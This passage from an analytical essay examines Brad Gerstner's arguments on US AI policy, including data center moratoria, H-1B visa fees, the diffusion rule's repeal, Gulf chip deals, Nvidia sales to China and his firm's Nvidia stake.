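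Gerstner's case for building faster doesn't apply to a moratorium in one state. New York became the first state to impose one on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused new data centers of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. Benzinga's *Trump Slams New York Data Center Moratorium as 'Terrible Decision'* (2026) reported the president's response. Developers can still build in Texas or Ohio, so New York's order shifts investment to other states more than it reduces it.

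The claim also makes overbuilding look more dangerous. If the economy depends so heavily on data centers that a pause would cause a recession, a collapse in demand for AI could cause one too, and building faster would increase the amount at risk. Gerstner's own money is exposed to both a pause and a collapse in demand. According to a profile by CEOInterviews, he said that 80% of his capital had been in "memory and logic and compute" companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

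His claim about China is too strong even for a national moratorium. American companies would keep the data centers they already had, and China would still be short of advanced chips. But the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin is too dismissive in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, where he calls it "complete BS" that China would win if America slowed down. Demand for computing has grown so fast that a year without new data centers would limit American companies' ability to train new models and serve more customers, and their lead would probably shrink.

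### Foreign researchers and the visa fee

AI companies also need researchers, and Gerstner criticized the administration's policy on hiring them from abroad. On September 19, 2025, a week before the Huang episode came out, Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which let American employers hire skilled foreigners. Gerstner said the fee seemed to favor big companies, because startups already struggled to afford such people. He thought even a $50,000 fee would have this effect. He makes the same argument about state AI laws.

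Huang was more careful. He called the fee "a great start" that probably "sets the bar a little too high," and said it at least eliminated illegal immigration. When Gerstner asked how, Huang revised the claim to say that it eliminated abuse of the H-1B program.

Gerstner wanted a strategy for recruiting and keeping the best researchers. He reminded Huang that Trump had talked during the campaign about giving green cards to science and engineering students when they graduate, and suggested making it easier for their families to come too. He compared the country to the Golden State Warriors, a basketball team that can keep winning championships only while the best players want to join. He then asked whether the administration had a broader plan, and Huang replied, "I don't know that I have an answer for that."

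Gerstner said a Chinese researcher at a leading American lab had told him that three years earlier, 90% of the top AI graduates of Chinese universities had wanted to come to the United States and had come. The researcher guessed that the share was now closer to 10 or 15%. Huang said he too saw more Chinese students thinking of going elsewhere. Those already in America have mostly stayed. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

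In October 2025 the immigration service clarified that the fee generally didn't apply to people changing their visa status from within the country. That exempted most of the students Gerstner had in mind, such as a Chinese AI researcher finishing a degree at Stanford. A startup hiring a similar researcher directly from Beijing still had to pay the fee.

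## His case for selling American AI chips abroad

Gerstner praised the repeal of the diffusion rule more directly than any of the administration's other AI measures. In BG2 Pod's *China, AI Immigration, Rare Earths & Chips, Tariffs, Markets* on June 5, 2025, he gave "huge credit" to Sacks and Lutnick for repealing the rule and reopening world markets. He believed the rule would have let China's AI stack win the global race.

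Gerstner argues that countries that build on American chips will tend to keep using American software and models, so the United States should supply them before China can. He is confident about applying this argument to friendly countries and more hesitant about applying it to China.

### The diffusion rule

The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* gives the fullest account of the rule. Eighteen close allies, including Britain and Australia, could buy advanced chips almost freely. Most other countries could each buy up to roughly 50,000 leading chips through 2027, or more if data center operators met security and reporting standards or their governments reached an agreement with Washington. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy any.

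The rule was also the first to control exports of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Nobody could send the weights of the most powerful closed models to China or Russia. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 allied countries could store them, and only in data centers with strict security. The rule exempted open-weight models.

The rule's defenders wanted to stop chips sold to third countries from being smuggled into China. They also wanted the largest data centers to stay in the United States and allied countries, so companies that built beyond the caps had to keep 75% of their AI computing power there. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* traces the rule to a 2024 deal that let Microsoft bring advanced AI technology to the United Arab Emirates. The Biden administration allowed the deal only after demanding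 that G42, Microsoft's Emirati partner, cut its ties with Chinese technology firms. The rule would have replaced such deals with a general system.

But the rule put some close allies in the capped group, including Poland and Estonia, both NATO members. Seven Republican senators warned that capped countries would turn to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. When the Commerce Department announced the rescission, it said the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status," according to CSET, a technology research center at Georgetown University.

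Gerstner's prediction went further than these complaints and was too strong for the years the caps covered. A week after he made it, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025 and would sell most of them in China. Countries that wanted more American chips than the caps allowed couldn't have bought many Chinese ones instead. The senators' worry makes more sense over a decade, because Chinese production could grow in that time while countries still resented the caps.

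### The Gulf deals

The department announced the rescission on May 13, 2025, the day Trump landed in Riyadh. At an investment forum there, Sacks said the United States could share its chips with trusted partners and still manage the security risks, Reuters reported. During the trip, the administration announced deals that would let Saudi Arabia and the Emirates import potentially more than a million advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

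Gerstner also went to the Middle East. A BG2 episode of May 22 covers his trip and the rescission, but its listing gives only the topics, not his opinions. Two weeks later he described a presentation about an advanced chip factory that TSMC might build in the Emirates, with some American government control. He said American factories might reach 15 to 20% of leading-edge capacity by 2030, and that the Emirati plant could raise the share under American influence to almost 40 or 50% within four years.

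That timetable is hard to believe. TSMC took more than four years from announcing its first Arizona factory to producing chips there in volume, and it started with an older process than its best in Taiwan. The Emirates have much less chipmaking experience than Arizona. A plant there would also be a doubtful backup in a war over Taiwan. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* warns that Gulf data centers are within easy range of drones and missiles, and a chip factory would be too.

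The main objection to the deals is that China could benefit from them. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* argues that nobody can easily guarantee that technology licensed for Riyadh or Abu Dhabi will stay there. Sacks answered in June 2025 that the chips come in two-ton server racks, which inspectors can count. That is a good reply to concerns about smuggling, but a Chinese company can also rent the chips over the internet without moving them.

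The deals also moved slowly. Older controls on more than 40 countries remained after the diffusion rule ended, so Gulf buyers still needed licenses. The Commerce Department approved the first large sales to G42 and to HUMAIN, a Saudi company, on November 19, 2025. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) puts the limit at 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a small fraction of the million the deals had suggested.

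In 2026 the administration loosened export controls on the Emirates much further. Just Security could not identify a clear American security interest in the change, and noted that Trump's family has financial ties to G42's royal owner through a cryptocurrency firm. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) more harshly describes Trump's approach as aimed partly at "self-enrichment." Gerstner wanted American companies to win open markets, but these sales depended on negotiations between governments. He isn't responsible for how the White House chose its partners.

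### The comparison with Google

In his September 2025 conversation with Huang, Gerstner based the argument on the history of the internet. He said that Google spread around the world and that democratic values spread with it through search. In BG2 Pod's *The Future of AI Computing* (2025), he added, "Google didn't have to go to Washington to get permission to do it." He credited Sacks with seeing that faster export licenses would help American chips, models and data centers win the same way.

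He then asked Huang whether the promises made at the top were reaching the officials who issue licenses. Huang answered that Lutnick "was all over it." A month earlier, though, thousands of license applications were waiting at the department's export bureau, and the Gulf companies did not get their licenses until two months after this exchange.

The comparison with Google works best as an explanation of why customers stay. A country whose engineers learn CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips, has a reason to keep buying them, much as people who were used to Google kept searching with it. But Google ran its service on its own computers and could withdraw it, whereas a buyer keeps the chips and can use them to design weapons as well as to run a chatbot.

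The early internet also needed permission to spread. In the 1990s, Washington treated strong encryption as a military good, and Netscape had to offer foreigners a version of its web browser with weaker security. The government largely dropped those limits in 2000, after companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals and that the technology was already available abroad. This example supports Gerstner better than the story of Google does, because export controls did fail here. But anyone could copy encryption software for free, while very few companies can make advanced AI chips.

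Google's history in China also complicates his case. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010, moved the service to Hong Kong, and later lost almost all access to the mainland. The Chinese government, not the US government, shut Google out, and in 2025 it turned against Nvidia too.

### China and the H20

Gerstner told Huang that selling to China was "a harder argument than diffusion to the rest of the world." He had disagreed with the administration about those sales. In mid-April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with the earlier limits. In practice, the requirement stopped the sales.

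Gerstner criticized the decision on April 24 in BG2 Pod's *Tariffs, Free Trade, Export Controls, H20 & Rare Earth Ban*. He called the idea that America could keep China away from frontier AI a distraction and "a losing strategy." The transcript doesn't name the speakers, but CEOInterviews' *Brad Gerstner on AI strategy* attributes the line to him, and the surrounding conversation supports this. He also called Nvidia and Huang "national heroes," as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Brad Gerstner on NVIDIA*, and thought it dangerous to demonize a company for selling a chip built to the government's specifications.

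Gerstner accepted some export controls. He said the United States shouldn't send China its best chips and needn't "make it easy on them," and he called the H20 "a very close call." Gurley, who was more radical, thought talk of winning made no sense because AI had no finish line. He also doubted that controls on a product sold in 120 countries could work.

Gerstner's main argument was that without competition from Nvidia's H20, Huawei could charge more for its chips and put the profits into better ones. He also cited the money America would lose. He estimated that Nvidia would earn $8 or $9 billion on $15 billion of H20 sales and pay "two or three billion" of it in tax, though at the 21% corporate rate the tax would be a little under $2 billion.

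In June he proposed trading Nvidia chips for Chinese rare earths, metals used in the magnets in electric motors. China had restricted exports of them, and American carmakers were running short. He suggested that Trump offer the B30, a planned chip without the high-bandwidth memory that made the H20 useful for training models. America would get magnets and several years to develop its own supply, and China would get a chip good enough to keep its developers on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform.

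One of his weaker arguments was that stopping $40 billion of chip sales would add $40 billion to the trade deficit. Nvidia's sales in China had been about $17 billion in its previous fiscal year, and TSMC made most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. A chip that goes from Taiwan to China isn't an American goods export, so the official deficit would barely change.

He also feared that a chip ban would make China more likely to invade Taiwan. China does have more to lose from a war if it can buy Taiwanese-made chips. But an invasion would be a poor way to get the chips, because TSMC's factories depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers that would probably stop coming.

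The administration soon moved toward his position. In July 2025 it promised Nvidia licenses for the H20, and Lutnick linked the decision to an agreement on rare earths. Gerstner had predicted something like this in April. Huang had lobbied Trump in person, which is a more likely cause of the reversal than the comments on BG2.

In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Lawfare called the deal unprecedented. Gerstner called the payment a "hedge" by a president who wasn't sure whether Huang or his critics were right. A hedge should pay out when the bet goes wrong, but the government would get this money either way. If the critics were right that the chips would strengthen China's military, 15% would be poor compensation. Gerstner also called it a "15% export tax" without objecting, although the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. AGSI, a Washington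 institute that studies the Gulf states, said governments there took the deal as a sign that chip policy was becoming more transactional.

China then discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's chips. Officials questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20, and in September they reportedly told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Gerstner said he was "really disappointed" but understood the reaction if the Chinese felt they were being sold obsolete chips.

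Lutnick said on CNBC in July that America was selling China only its fourth-best chip and wanted to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. This was an insulting version of Gerstner's own argument. It is difficult to keep China dependent once it has heard the plan, and Gerstner's hopes for the H20 relied on Beijing accepting a dependence it had spent years trying to end.

Trump went further in December 2025 and allowed sales of the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. Gregory Allen, an AI policy analyst at CSIS, argues against this in its *White House Greenlights H200 Exports, DOE Unveils Genesis Mission*. The H200 has about six times the H20's computing power but belongs to the generation before Blackwell, so it falls between the chips Gerstner wanted to sell and those he wanted to hold back. Gerstner has no known statement on the H200.

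### Whether controls hold China back

In April 2025, Gerstner proposed judging American policy by whether "we widen the gap" with China. He accepted that it could make sense to deny a technology to a country unable to develop it, as with nuclear weapons, but he thought China was too close to developing its own AI chips for that approach to make sense. The dispute over chip exports is therefore mostly about how soon Huawei can replace Nvidia.

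He based his claim that it was close on a new Huawei system that linked 384 chips. He conceded that Huawei might need two or three times as many chips, and as much power, to match Nvidia, but answered that China had plenty of power. Huawei would also have to make the extra chips, though, and export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Huawei can't buy those machines with its extra profits, but it can fund research into Chinese ones, so his argument is stronger over ten years than over two.

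Kessler put Huawei's 2025 output at no more than 200,000 chips. That is at most half of what a single one-gigawatt data center needs, which Huang put at 400,000 to 500,000 Nvidia chips. Gerstner himself said Huawei needed more chips than Nvidia to do the same work. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Huang's remark to Gerstner that China was "nanoseconds behind us."

Gerstner's concern about developers is more convincing. Gurley explained in April that Chinese companies that had worked with Nvidia's chips would start working with Huawei's, and that together they would improve Huawei's chips over time. But China has also pressed its companies to avoid Nvidia, so permission to sell the H20 might not have kept them on CUDA.

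Gerstner overstated how many developers were at stake when he said half of the world's AI researchers and developers were in China. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked leading AI researchers, found that 47% of them in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, but only 28% worked there. Many of the others worked in the United States, where they already used Nvidia's chips.

Gerstner wanted faster exports to friendly countries and no cutting-edge chips for China. Those exports can weaken the controls on China unless the licenses also limit who may rent the chips. Just Security warned that the looser rules for the Emirates might make it easier for China to access American chips through Gulf data centers.

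The evidence from 2025 supports limits on powerful chips by Gerstner's test, because Huawei couldn't make enough chips to replace them. The limits may also push Chinese engineers toward Huawei, as he warned, and that harm may take years to appear. The case for limits is weaker for a chip like the B30, which would have added little to China's ability to train models.

Gerstner's comparison of AI to the nuclear program of the 1940s is another problem for his case, because the United States did not sell the Soviet Union a weaker version of its uranium plants. Huang answered that "Nobody needs atomic bombs. Everybody needs AI." This is a fair reason to sell AI to hospitals and factories around the world, but a weaker reason to supply a military rival, because its armed forces need AI too.

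### Altimeter's investment in Nvidia

Gerstner himself raised the conflict of interest, but as it applied to Huang. He said a skeptic would think that "Jensen just wants to sell more chips" and doesn't care what that means for America. Huang replied that wanting American industry to grow "doesn't make me wrong." Gerstner then vouched for Huang's patriotism.

The same objection applies to Gerstner. Altimeter has a large long-term position in Nvidia, and in this conversation he predicted that Nvidia would probably become the first company worth $10 trillion. While discussing Nvidia's competitors, he said "We're investors throughout the ecosystem," but he didn't repeat this when the subject turned to China. He knew how much export policy mattered to shareholders, having remarked in April that an investor could like Nvidia and wake up one morning to find $12 billion of its sales gone.

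Huang's reply is logically correct, since a speaker's chance to profit doesn't make an argument worse. But listeners can't check every claim about Huawei's factories or Beijing's intentions, so they have to rely partly on the speaker's judgment. Gerstner's financial interest is a good reason to look for other evidence, especially when he and Huang agree.

His financial interests in chip exports are mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic, which Altimeter has also backed, could lose customers if Chinese labs had more chips. The firm also invests in Google and Broadcom, which make or design rival chips. In May 2026, Gerstner said the firm was reducing its holdings of stocks that had passed its price targets, so its 2025 positions are a poor guide to what it would gain from chip sales now.

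He also opposed selling China the most advanced chips, even though those sales would have earned Nvidia the most. This is weak evidence of independence, because he said at the time that Nvidia accepted the same limit.
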